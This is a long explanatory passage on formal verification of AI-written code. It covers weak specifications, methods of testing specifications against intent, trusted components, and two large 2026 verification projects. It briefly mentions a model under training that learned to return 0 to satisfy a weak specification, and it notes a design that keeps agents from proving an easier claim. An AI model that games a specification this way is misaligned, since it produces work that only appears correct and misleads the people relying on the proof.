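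Keeping a specification unchanged does not help if it was weak from the start, as Tan's cowbell task shows. Before any proof began, Breen and colleagues therefore examined the 250 specifications that a model had helped write for their benchmark. Static checks confirmed that each had a postcondition and that none was trivially true. A model compared the specifications with the problem texts and flagged 14 (5.6%) for correction. One represented a set of chosen objects as a list without forbidding repeats, so it would have allowed a program to choose the same object twice.

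They also tried to verify placeholders and, for the 234 specifications where it was possible, programs that always return a constant or an empty result. None of these useless programs verified. This test takes little effort and would immediately expose the contract `m >= 0`, because a program that returns 0 satisfies it. It would also expose an impossible precondition, because any program satisfies such a contract. It would miss an incomplete contract that still rules out these programs. If `Largest` has only the `forall` line, the constant programs fail because no constant is at least as large as every element of every list, but the contract still admits wrong answers.

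AxDafny verified 127 programs on the 200 easy and medium problems. When Breen and colleagues ran these on the original tests, 38 passed, 83 exceeded the time limit and 6 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, but a program that runs out of time has not answered every test, so only 38 are known to have answered them all correctly. The specifications omitted the original problems' time limits, so the model could choose slow programs that were easy to prove.

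For impossible assumptions there is also a direct test, which is to prove that some input x satisfies the precondition:

```
there is an x with pre(x)
```

Djinnlang's two obligations do not rule out a precondition that no input satisfies. Both begin with pre(x), so both are true in that case. A separate formula can state that some input satisfies pre(x). For `Largest`, the list 5, 3, 7 proves this formula. For Kimina's theorem, the formula would be that 3ˣ = 5 for some natural number x, which Lean can refute. However, one example shows only that the precondition admits at least one input. The precondition `a.Length > 10` passes the test with any list of eleven numbers, although it excludes the list 5, 3, 7.

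## Testing a specification against what the person meant

If a person wanted the largest number and the contract specified the smallest, checks for trivial contracts and impossible preconditions would not catch the mistake. The contract's only fault is that it doesn't match the requirement, and only the person can judge that. Every method of testing a specification either uses a substitute for the person's judgement, such as a set of known answers, or asks the person an easier question than whether a formula is right.

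### Known answers and altered answers

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tests whether a specification is too strict or too weak, using a few inputs whose right outputs are known. The specification should accept every such pair. A script then alters each output in up to five ways and measures how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects:

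```
too strict?  the specification must accept (i, o) for every test (i, o)
too weak?    score = altered pairs (i, o') it rejects / altered pairs tried
```

A score of 1 means the specification rejected every altered pair. Lahiri calls the two properties soundness and completeness, but here they are properties of the specification, not the checker.

Many Dafny contracts contain "for all" conditions that a computer cannot run directly, so Lahiri uses Dafny to decide each case by proof. Lahiri's script fixes the input, replaces the method's body with a single assignment of the output being tested, and runs the verifier on the result, so no real implementation is needed.

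One task in the test set was to find the shared elements of two arrays. GPT-4 had written a contract equivalent to this one:

```
ensures forall x :: x in common ==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |common| ==> common[i] != common[j]
```

The first line means that everything in the result occurs in both arrays, and the second that the result has no repeats. The researchers who compiled the test set reviewed this contract and rated it "strong". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5], which the contract accepts. It rejects the altered result [6], because 6 is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4] and [5], and it scored only 0.6. It accepts an empty result too, since the first line restricts only the elements in the result. Changing `==>` to `<==>`, which means "exactly when", adds the missing requirement that everything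 in both arrays must be in the result. The corrected contract accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4], which is right because the task did not mention order.

Lahiri's script could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the set. Its scores mostly agreed with the researchers' ratings, but at least three contracts they had rated strong were too weak. The script also found a contract that required keeping one copy of each duplicated value, where the tests required removing every copy. It revealed mistakes in the tests too, such as one that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

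The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the script tries. The script alters a whole number by adding or subtracting a random amount from 1 to 10. For `Largest` on the list 5, 3, 7, the right output is 7 and there are 20 possible alterations. A contract with only the `forall` line rejects the ten smaller numbers and accepts the ten larger ones, so its expected score is 0.5. A contract with only the `exists` line accepts just 5 and 3, so its expected score is 0.9, even though a program that always returns the first element satisfies it. Random numbers seldom resemble the mistakes programs make. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri asks for alterations that imitate natural errors by people and AI.

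The tests can also serve as assertions for the verifier to prove from the contract, as in VeriStruct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) uses them this way in Dafny to reveal incomplete postconditions. This check needs no altered outputs, because Dafny cannot prove that the result is 4, 5 if the contract also allows 4 alone. For the same reason, the assertion fails for the corrected contract, which also allows 5, 4.

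The result of any test that relies on proof also depends on the prover. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, a wrong output counts against a specification only if a model can prove that the specification accepts it, so a weak prover can hide a specification's flaws.

### Running the postcondition as code

Running a postcondition avoids this problem when the formula allows it. For `Largest`, the two conditions become loops over the list, which in Python would be:

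```
all(x <= m for x in a) and any(x == m for x in a)
```

When `a` is 5, 3, 7, this is true for `m = 7` and false for `m = 5` or `m = 9`. The tool Post2Exe does this conversion from Verus to executable Rust. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues built it in *VeriContest* (2026) to check their benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a description, a specification, a program that the contest site accepted, and a proof.

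Their wrong outputs resemble natural mistakes more closely. For each problem, a model writes five plausible but faulty programs, and a second tool makes small edits to the correct program. The researchers run these programs and collect the outputs that differ from the right ones. They alter outputs directly only when the programs don't produce enough wrong ones. On average, a problem has 246 right pairs and 2,255 wrong ones.

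Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People reviewed the others, such as those with a "for all" over infinitely many values. The check found 60 postconditions that were too weak. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted −9 and −8.

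As Vempaty and colleagues note, this kind of check misses any part of the requirement that no test exercises. All the test inputs are valid, so the check also can't detect a precondition that accepts invalid inputs. For specifications written by models, Xie and colleagues therefore check the precondition separately, by proving it equivalent to the reference precondition.

They gave ten models one attempt at each part of the work. These are the results for three of them:

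| Model | Specification from description | Code from description | Proof for given specification and code | Whole chain from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |

If GPT-5.5's successes in the three parts were independent, it would complete all three on 7.7% of the problems (0.572 × 0.975 × 0.138), which is close to its actual rate.

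The proof column is out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) translated the benchmark into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5, which could retry after errors, proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Using Verus itself, with up to ten attempts, it also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Both experiments gave the model the specifications. If proofs always succeeded and GPT-5.5's other two rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would complete about 56% of the chains, and nearly all the failures would be bad specifications.

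### Asking about cases where candidates disagree

A benchmark has reference answers, but a person with a new request usually doesn't. That person can still judge an example, and a model can help by choosing one worth judging. The TiCoder system, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, starts from an ordinary-language request. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the person the test that divides the programs most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

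```
min(p, f) / max(p, f)
```

Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, and four drop every number that repeats. A test that turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3 scores 0 because all ten programs pass. A test that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4 scores 4/6 because four programs pass and six fail, so TiCoder shows the person this test. The person can answer that the test is right, wrong or outside what the program has to handle, and in one version can supply the correct output. TiCoder removes the six programs that fail if the person says the test is right, or the four that pass if the person says it is wrong. After a few rounds, the person receives the remaining programs and the approved tests.

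In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged generated code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, and they reported less mental effort when using it. A larger experiment used the reference solution instead of a person to answer TiCoder's questions. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the first program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. These models are all old now, and newer ones leave less room for such a gain.

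TiCoder can ask only about differences that appear among its candidate programs. If 5% of a model's programs follow the less common reading of "remove duplicates", the chance that none of 20 programs follows it is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. When that happens, no test separates the two readings, so TiCoder never asks the person which one they meant.

A single example also shows the correct output for only one input. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), the person instead chooses between descriptions of how the program should behave on a whole family of inputs. For lists with a repeated number, the options might be to keep one copy or to remove every copy. Each candidate program must fit exactly one option, so any answer rules out the candidates that fit the others. The method assumes that the intended program is among the candidates.

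Another approach is to ask questions before writing any formula. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask up to three or ten questions about each of 189 programming tasks and then rewrite the description. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could see the reference specification, answered the questions. Real developers would often be less precise. A model then translated the new description into a Lean specification. When GPT-5.6 did the translation, the success rate rose from 59.3% to 65.6% under either limit. With up to three questions, it gained 24 tasks and lost 12, a difference that could still be chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the translation, the rate fell from 60.3% to 57.7% with up to three questions and to 56.1% with up to ten. Fewer of its specifications compiled, and more of its postconditions failed. Good answers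 are evidently not enough if the translation into Lean then goes wrong.

### Showing behaviours that separate two formulas

Examples of input and output do not suit requirements about how a system behaves over time. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system from Stanford and NASA that handles these requirements by showing the person short sequences of states, called traces.

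One requirement says that an autopilot must latch a pull-up when a sensor exceeds its limits, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. A model splits this sentence into parts and translates each into several candidate phrases in a restricted English such as FRET's. For instance, "upon limit" refers to the first time the limit is exceeded, and "whenever limit" refers to every time. The person confirms that the parts together preserve the requirement.

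ARTEMIS then takes one part at a time, so a trace for the pull-up contains only the pull-up signal. Three of the nine candidates for that part differ as follows:

| Pull-up signal at steps 1, 2, 3 | "immediately" | "at the next point" | "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off, off | allows | forbids | allows |
| off, on, off | forbids | allows | allows |
| off, off, on | forbids | forbids | allows |

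A person who accepts the second trace and rejects the third has chosen "at the next point" without reading a formula. To keep the number of questions small, ARTEMIS looks for the trace t that maximizes

```
min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t)
```

Ideally, either answer removes half the candidates, so n candidates need about log₂ n traces. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, separates candidates in pairs and may need n − 1 traces. For the nine pull-up candidates, ARTEMIS needed three traces, while LTLTalk's pairwise method could need eight.

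Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. It never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk, and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. Its traces contained only about three variables each.

In this comparison, a program stood in for the person and accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it never misread one. With a real person, a single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. The right formula may also be missing from the start. For 14% of the requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced no plausible formula after 1,000 attempts, and the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates so the comparison could go ahead. In practice, without those formulas,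 the person would have answered every question and still ended up with a wrong one.

### Cross-checking the code, the comment and the contract

Comparing several descriptions of the same program takes even less of the person's time. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks that a program, its contract and a comment in ordinary language all agree. Dafny performs one of the six checks by verifying the program against the contract. For each of the other five, GPT-4 recreates one of the three texts from another alone.

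| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| contract | program | outputs on a set of inputs |
| comment | program | outputs on a set of inputs |
| comment | contract | Dafny must prove the two equivalent |
| contract | comment | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |
| program | comment | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |

The paper's worked example is a method that finds the largest number in an array. If its contract had only the `exists` line, GPT-4 might well write a program that returns the first element, and its outputs would differ from the original's. Clover hides the method's name for this check because a model given the name could write the right program without using the contract.

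On a set of textbook-level Dafny programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six wrong programs in an existing collection. Some false rejections are likely with this design, because models write code less reliably from a contract than from prose. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of the problems from the description but only 77.4% from the specification alone. A common error among the models tested was copying specification-only Verus types into executable code. Later benchmarks such as CLEVER and Verina check a model's specification against a reference or tests rather than against the model's other output.

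Clover requires a comment that determines the result for every input. "Remove duplicates" does not qualify, because it can mean keeping one copy of each number or removing every number that repeats. If somebody uses it anyway, the model will probably write a comment, a contract and a program that all follow the first reading. All six checks can then succeed even if the person meant the second.

### Errors that the artefacts share

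Agreement between a specification and its tests is good evidence that both are right only if errors in one could have occurred without the same errors in the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misreads 10% of requirements when it writes specifications and 10% when it writes tests, and that two misreadings of the same requirement always match. If the errors are independent, both are right for 81% of requirements and both are wrong for 1%, so about 1.2% of the cases in which they agree are wrong. If the tests instead repeat 80% of the specification's misreadings, both are right for 88% and both are wrong for 8%, so 8.3% of the agreeing cases are wrong, only slightly better than the original 10%.

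A faulty program can also mislead the model that writes its contract. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a contest problem with a C program and asked for a formal contract. The models were not told that 903 of the programs were wrong. A faithful contract should make the proof fail for those programs.

With GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 33 of the wrong programs. Tests indicated that 27 of their contracts described what the faulty code did, and the other 6 were merely too weak. Across all three models, 111 of the 185 contracts behind wrong acceptances described the faulty behavior.

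With GPT-5.5's contracts, the verifier accepted 33 of 903 wrong programs, which is less than 4%, but it also accepted only 126 of 500 correct ones. If half of all submitted programs were wrong, about 13% of the accepted ones would be wrong. The figure would be about 33% with DeepSeek V4 Pro's contracts and 39% with GPT-5.4 mini's. These models ran with their reasoning modes off and might do better with them on.

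When the models worked out the conditions from the requirement alone, before seeing the code, the number of faithful contracts for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated repair raised it to 799, although GPT-5.5's own total fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also found that the prose-based HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

Evidence about a specification is more independent when it comes from a source other than the model that wrote it. VeriContest takes its correct outputs from programs that the contest sites had accepted, and TiCoder gets its answers from the person. Some systems translate a policy document several times with the same model and compare the results, which can expose random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

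### What human reviewers catch and miss

Reading the specification is the most direct test, and experts catch many errors this way. The reviewers of Lahiri's test set correctly marked as wrong the contract that kept one copy of each duplicate. They also recognised that a contract for counting certain substrings was weak, because it required only that the result be zero or more.

The three contracts that they overrated each leave out a requirement. The contract for common elements does not require all of them to be in the result. The one for the largest difference between two elements requires a number at least as large as every difference, but the number need not be one of those differences. The third, for removing one array's elements from another, limits what may remain but does not require everything else to remain. Every condition in the contracts is true of the right answer, so a reviewer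 who checks them line by line finds no mistake. It is harder to notice what is missing, as it was for the language models that Chen and colleagues tested.

VeriContest suggests how often careful reviewers miss weak postconditions. Experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness, but tests with wrong outputs then revealed 60 weak postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark. Xie and colleagues describe postconditions as hard to judge by inspection.

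In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated contracts for C functions on how well they explained the program and captured its purpose. The students rated the SpecSyn system's contracts about as highly as the reference contracts. These ratings are weaker evidence than a test would be, because the study did not check whether the students would notice a missing condition.

The case for reading a formula instead of the code is that the formula leaves out the algorithm. The contract for `Largest` has three lines and stays the same however the program searches the list. For larger problems, the specification can be not much shorter than the program. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33. The median proof has 94 lines, but nobody has to read it. Many programmers can also follow a loop more easily than nested "for all" conditions, and Mendoza and colleagues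 consider checking a temporal formula as hard as writing one. But developers in the TiCoder study judged only 40% of generated code correctly without help, so reading code is not a reliable alternative. None of these studies compared how many errors the same people missed in a contract and in a program.

Reviewers would probably judge a specification better if they saw a few of its consequences alongside the formula. A tool can search for an input for which the specification accepts two different outputs, then ask whether the person wants to allow both. For the contract that experts rated strong, it could show the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10 with an empty result, which anyone who knows what "shared elements" means could reject.

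## What remains trusted, and two large verifications of 2026

Even a specification that captures exactly what a person meant leaves something to trust. Premise 1 was that the program P meets the specification S, but a checker never handles a running program. It works with P*, a formal description of the program, and with M, a set of formal rules for how the programming language or the machine behaves. Premise 1 therefore has two parts:

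```
1a. P* meets S, if everything behaves according to M.
1b. P* and M match the program and the machine that people use.
```

A sound checker can prove 1a but not all of 1b, because 1b is partly about a physical machine. People can test 1b, or choose P* and M so that less can go wrong.

### Errors outside the proof

An error in the checker undermines 1a. Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into its kernel, and a system called BCF applies proof-carrying code to them, so it needs a proof checker. Nobody has proved BCF's checker correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker with a soundness proof and compares the two on about 64 million automatically altered proofs. This is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for failures. When BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker had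 a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the researchers read each such step to find out which. Fuzzing exposed five of the bugs they list, including two they found no other way. Some other inputs could halt the machine if its kernel was set to stop at internal warnings.

Keel itself never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Its soundness proof assumes that the compiled C code behaves according to a formal description of C, and the 64 million runs tested that assumption.

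The formal model of the machine can also be wrong. RISC-V, an openly published processor design, has a formal model written in the Sail language. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses this model, Rocq and AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system, from the bytes of its compiled kernel. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one in the Sail model and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. A bug in xv6 blocks the proof of any claim it violates. A mistake in the model is more dangerous, because a proof can succeed under rules the real processor does not follow.

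The Ethereum Foundation relies on the same Sail processor model for Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The Foundation also lists as trusted the tools that translate that model and SP1's constraints into Lean, any later compilation, and the theorem statements with their assumptions.

Systems like SP1 prove the execution of the compiled program, so they cannot detect a compiler's mistake. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, the proof is still valid, but it applies to the wrong program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this threat using known bugs in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust and several other languages. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had up to four hours per bug to find a valid Rust program that triggers it. The study kept only the bugs for which running the program confirmed the wrong result.

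Programs also depend on supporting code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, an access beyond the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime, the code every compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime.

Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux, which includes verified code, had a similar problem in late 2025. It silently produced wrong outputs on certain platforms because of a fault in a layer beneath the verified part. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises Cryspen for fixing the bug without announcing it, and questions whether the field habitually promises too much. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* defends the method, arguing that it removes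 whole classes of bugs from large parts of a codebase and so lets testers concentrate on the rest. Testers can do this only if they know which parts the proofs leave out, and Cryspen has begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

### A language model's version of the program

These errors were in tools that many people use and test. P* is much less reliable if a language model writes it by reading the code.

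Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case reported by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software development kit in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding more, but they do not think it shows that the code is correct. A programmer can easily confirm a bug found in the formal version by looking for it in the real code, but a successful proof gives them nothing similar to check. Claude may have dropped an error path, or assumed that a function never starts again before its first call has finished, and the proof would still succeed.

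Here is an invented example, a Python version of `Largest`:

```
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

A model could translate this function line by line into Dafny, with a list of integers as input, and prove it correct with the usual invariants. But a Python list can also contain NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Python treats both 3 > NaN and NaN > 3 as false. Given the list [NaN, 3], the function starts with NaN and never replaces it, so it returns NaN instead of 3. The Dafny proof is correct, but it applies only to a program that accepts only integers.

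A mechanical translator avoids the model's guesswork by applying fixed rules based on a formal semantics, a precise definition of what each construct in the source language does. Researchers can prove each rule correct and extend the result to whole programs by induction on the structure of the program, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. Tolmach and Klaus see an advantage in mechanical translation even without such a proof, because a wrong rule affects every program that uses the construct and one repair fixes them all, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

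If the formal version can run, differential fuzzing offers a cheaper check. A tool runs the original program and the formal version on the same inputs and compares the results. Suppose they disagree on a share p of the inputs that the tool generates. The chance that n independent tests all miss the disagreement is

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

If a disagreement occurs on one input in a million, a million tests will miss it about 37% of the time, and three million tests about 5% of the time. But that rate depends on how the tool generates inputs. If it takes the input type from the Dafny version, it will generate only integers, and no number of tests will find the NaN error.

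Sometimes the formal version is deliberately simpler than the code, as in a model of how several servers agree on a value. It then needs a refinement argument, which shows that it includes every relevant behaviour of the code. According to Tolmach and Klaus, automatic formalization tends to skip this step, and TLA+ models written by language models have failed to match real systems.

### Fetzer's objection

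In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. Premises about an abstract machine can be true by definition, because the machine has no behaviour beyond its rules. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, so a claim about what it will do is a prediction that needs evidence from observation. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance on a real machine, even in theory.

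The practical reply to Fetzer's objection is that a proof is still useful even if he is right. Engineers calculate whether a bridge will hold from measured properties of steel, and nobody rejects the calculation because the measurements are empirical. A proof of `Largest` likewise reduces a question about infinitely many lists to a question about a few kinds of machine instruction. Those instructions are the same for every program, so chip makers and researchers can test them thoroughly once and everyone can use the result. The objection also applies to testing a program directly, since a program that passed yesterday can fail tomorrow on a damaged chip.

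The reply is weaker when someone is attacking the system. Random hardware faults are rare whether or not the model includes them, but an attacker looks for whatever the model leaves out. A proof that a program never outputs a secret key does not protect the key if the program's running time depends on it and an attacker can measure that time.

Researchers can shorten the step from formal rules to a physical machine by proving claims about compiled code, though they can't remove it. P* is then a copy of the bytes the processor will execute, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler or a formal semantics for C or Rust. Two large projects in late 2026 took this approach.

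### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The claims came from existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source software continuously, and each test has an entry point, usually a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. A simple one in C might look like this:

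```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one input after another and waits for something to go wrong. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same expectation into a claim about every input up to a limit:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test, run on x in the modelled environment, exits normally
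```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Over a few weeks, Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

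How much such a claim covers depends on what the fuzz test checks. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the proof shows that compression loses nothing, because a failed assertion counts as a failure. For the simple test above, the proof shows only that `parse_document` doesn't crash, so a version that returned immediately without reading the document would also pass.

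This weakness did less harm here than in the cowbell task, where a model under training learned to return 0. People had already written these libraries to do useful work, so nobody had shaped them to fit the claim. The exception is code that Claude changed during the project to fix bugs it found. A patch that made a parser reject some valid documents would still satisfy the no-crash claim, so a team that adopts one of these patches still needs its ordinary tests. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

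OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. It gives about 600,000 lines for a binary (a compiled program) with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML-parsing library. These bugs are the most tangible result, because a maintainer can reproduce a crash without trusting the proof, the processor model or Claude.

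The proofs have narrow conditions. Each concerns a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, which contains all the library code it needs and runs on a model of RISC-V and Linux. They do not cover other ways of calling the same library or rule out bugs that produce a wrong answer without violating an assertion. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library that the program loads when it starts. The proofs do not cover the machine code those people run, although a fix to the source code helps them too.

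Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the common case is. The project, which began in mid-September 2026, models x86 in Lean and includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux computers. Even a simple program runs a lot of glibc code before it reaches its own. This includes a routine that compares two pieces of text, and the version that glibc selects for the project's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version from the smaller library in the Anthropic proofs.

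Zellic and V12 have proved a security property for complete runs of one such program. They assume, among other things, that the processor is the same model as in their development machine, that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. An accurate summary of their theorem would also mention that it allows a run to crash during start-up, before reaching the program's own code, though it restricts what the program may do before then.

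In the Anthropic project, whoever wrote each fuzz test had already chosen what to run and what to assert. The translation started from code and hardly involved ordinary language, so Claude did not have to work out what the library's users wanted. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a smaller result, that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. That description is in English, so someone had to turn it into a formal specification before the proof could begin. But it is a precise technical standard that programmers have implemented for decades, which makes it much easier to formalize than an ordinary request.

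### Signal's protocol in machine code

The second project took on a harder kind of claim, about security. Signal is a messaging app whose protocol encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of `libsignal`, the protocol's reference implementation, at the level of machine code. The proofs use a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of most current phones.

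They cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and it is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. The four properties are authentication, secrecy of the handshake, forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after keys are stolen.

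A human-guided agent writes the Lean specification, and people approve it. A team of agents then looks for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification, so the agents cannot succeed by proving something easier.

The technical report gives about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine semantics, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", but the technical report is the more detailed source. A German news article also titled *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the text.

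The 26,000 lines are a small percentage of a very large text, but at 40 lines a page they fill 650 pages, and a mistake on any page could matter. However, some of these lines describe AArch64, and other projects can reuse and check that description.

DeepMind tested whether the specification could detect real errors by putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. According to Schock, the system produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the altered code was insecure. These proofs are better evidence that the specification detects errors than failed attempts to prove security would be. They are also evidence that the specification is not vacuous, since no program can violate a trivially true security claim. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using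 AI*, quotes a *Wired* report that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined.

Proofs about cryptography also need assumptions about the cryptography itself. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker can intercept, replace and combine messages but can learn nothing about the content of an encrypted message without the key. Such a proof can expose a flaw in the order of the messages or the use of the keys. In a computational proof, the attacker is any efficient algorithm, and the proof limits its chance of success on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs of both kinds, but neither kind would protect users if somebody found a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problems.

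The proofs also cover only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they concern one compiled harness, a small program that uses `libsignal` for one-to-one sessions and messages, and not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists exclusions including group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical signs such as timing or power use. Key generation is a notable gap because a phone that generated predictable keys would be insecure even if every proved property held.

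Within those limits, the result goes further than earlier protocol proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. A proof about the design alone would miss a programmer's mistake in implementing it, but the bytes of the harness include any such mistake in the code the harness uses.

Here human experts chose the claims, and they and the agent translated ideas such as forward secrecy from ordinary language into Lean. That translation involves decisions. If messages arrive out of order, for example, a phone using this kind of ratchet keeps the key for a missing message until it arrives. Someone who steals the phone's memory in the meantime can read that message, even though it was sent before the theft. "Stealing today's keys never exposes earlier messages" is therefore too strict,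 and an accurate specification has to state which messages the protocol protects. Cryptographers have worked on such definitions for decades, and Signal's staff commented on the methodology.

Both projects are strong evidence that models can now write proofs about code that people use, at a scale no human team could match in a few weeks. Neither project measured how often an unguided model would state the right claim, so they are weak evidence about how well a model reads a requirement. Anthropic and Theorem started from executable tests, and DeepMind's agent worked under expert guidance on concepts that already had careful definitions.

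### The phrase "formally verified software"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" because it leaves out what a reader would need to judge. Keles is optimistic about formal verification itself, but wants claims to take the form "formally verifying X properties of Y" and to list what must be trusted for the proof to hold.

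The argument starts with the point that a verification claim is much harder to confirm than a bug report. A bug report claims that at least one input makes the program fail, and anyone can confirm it by running that input. A verification claim covers every input, and confirming it means reviewing all the trusted parts.

Keles adds that verified systems used to come with social evidence. When researchers announced CompCert or the seL4 kernel, readers could assume that the main theorem was not trivial, because the work took years, other experts reviewed it, and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Later projects built on both systems, and people still found bugs in them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. The number of people who can review a specification has not grown nearly as fast, so most new claims will receive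 much less scrutiny than CompCert did.

De Millo and colleagues' argument about the social side of proof now applies to the definitions rather than the proofs. Machines can now write definitions faster than a community can discuss them.

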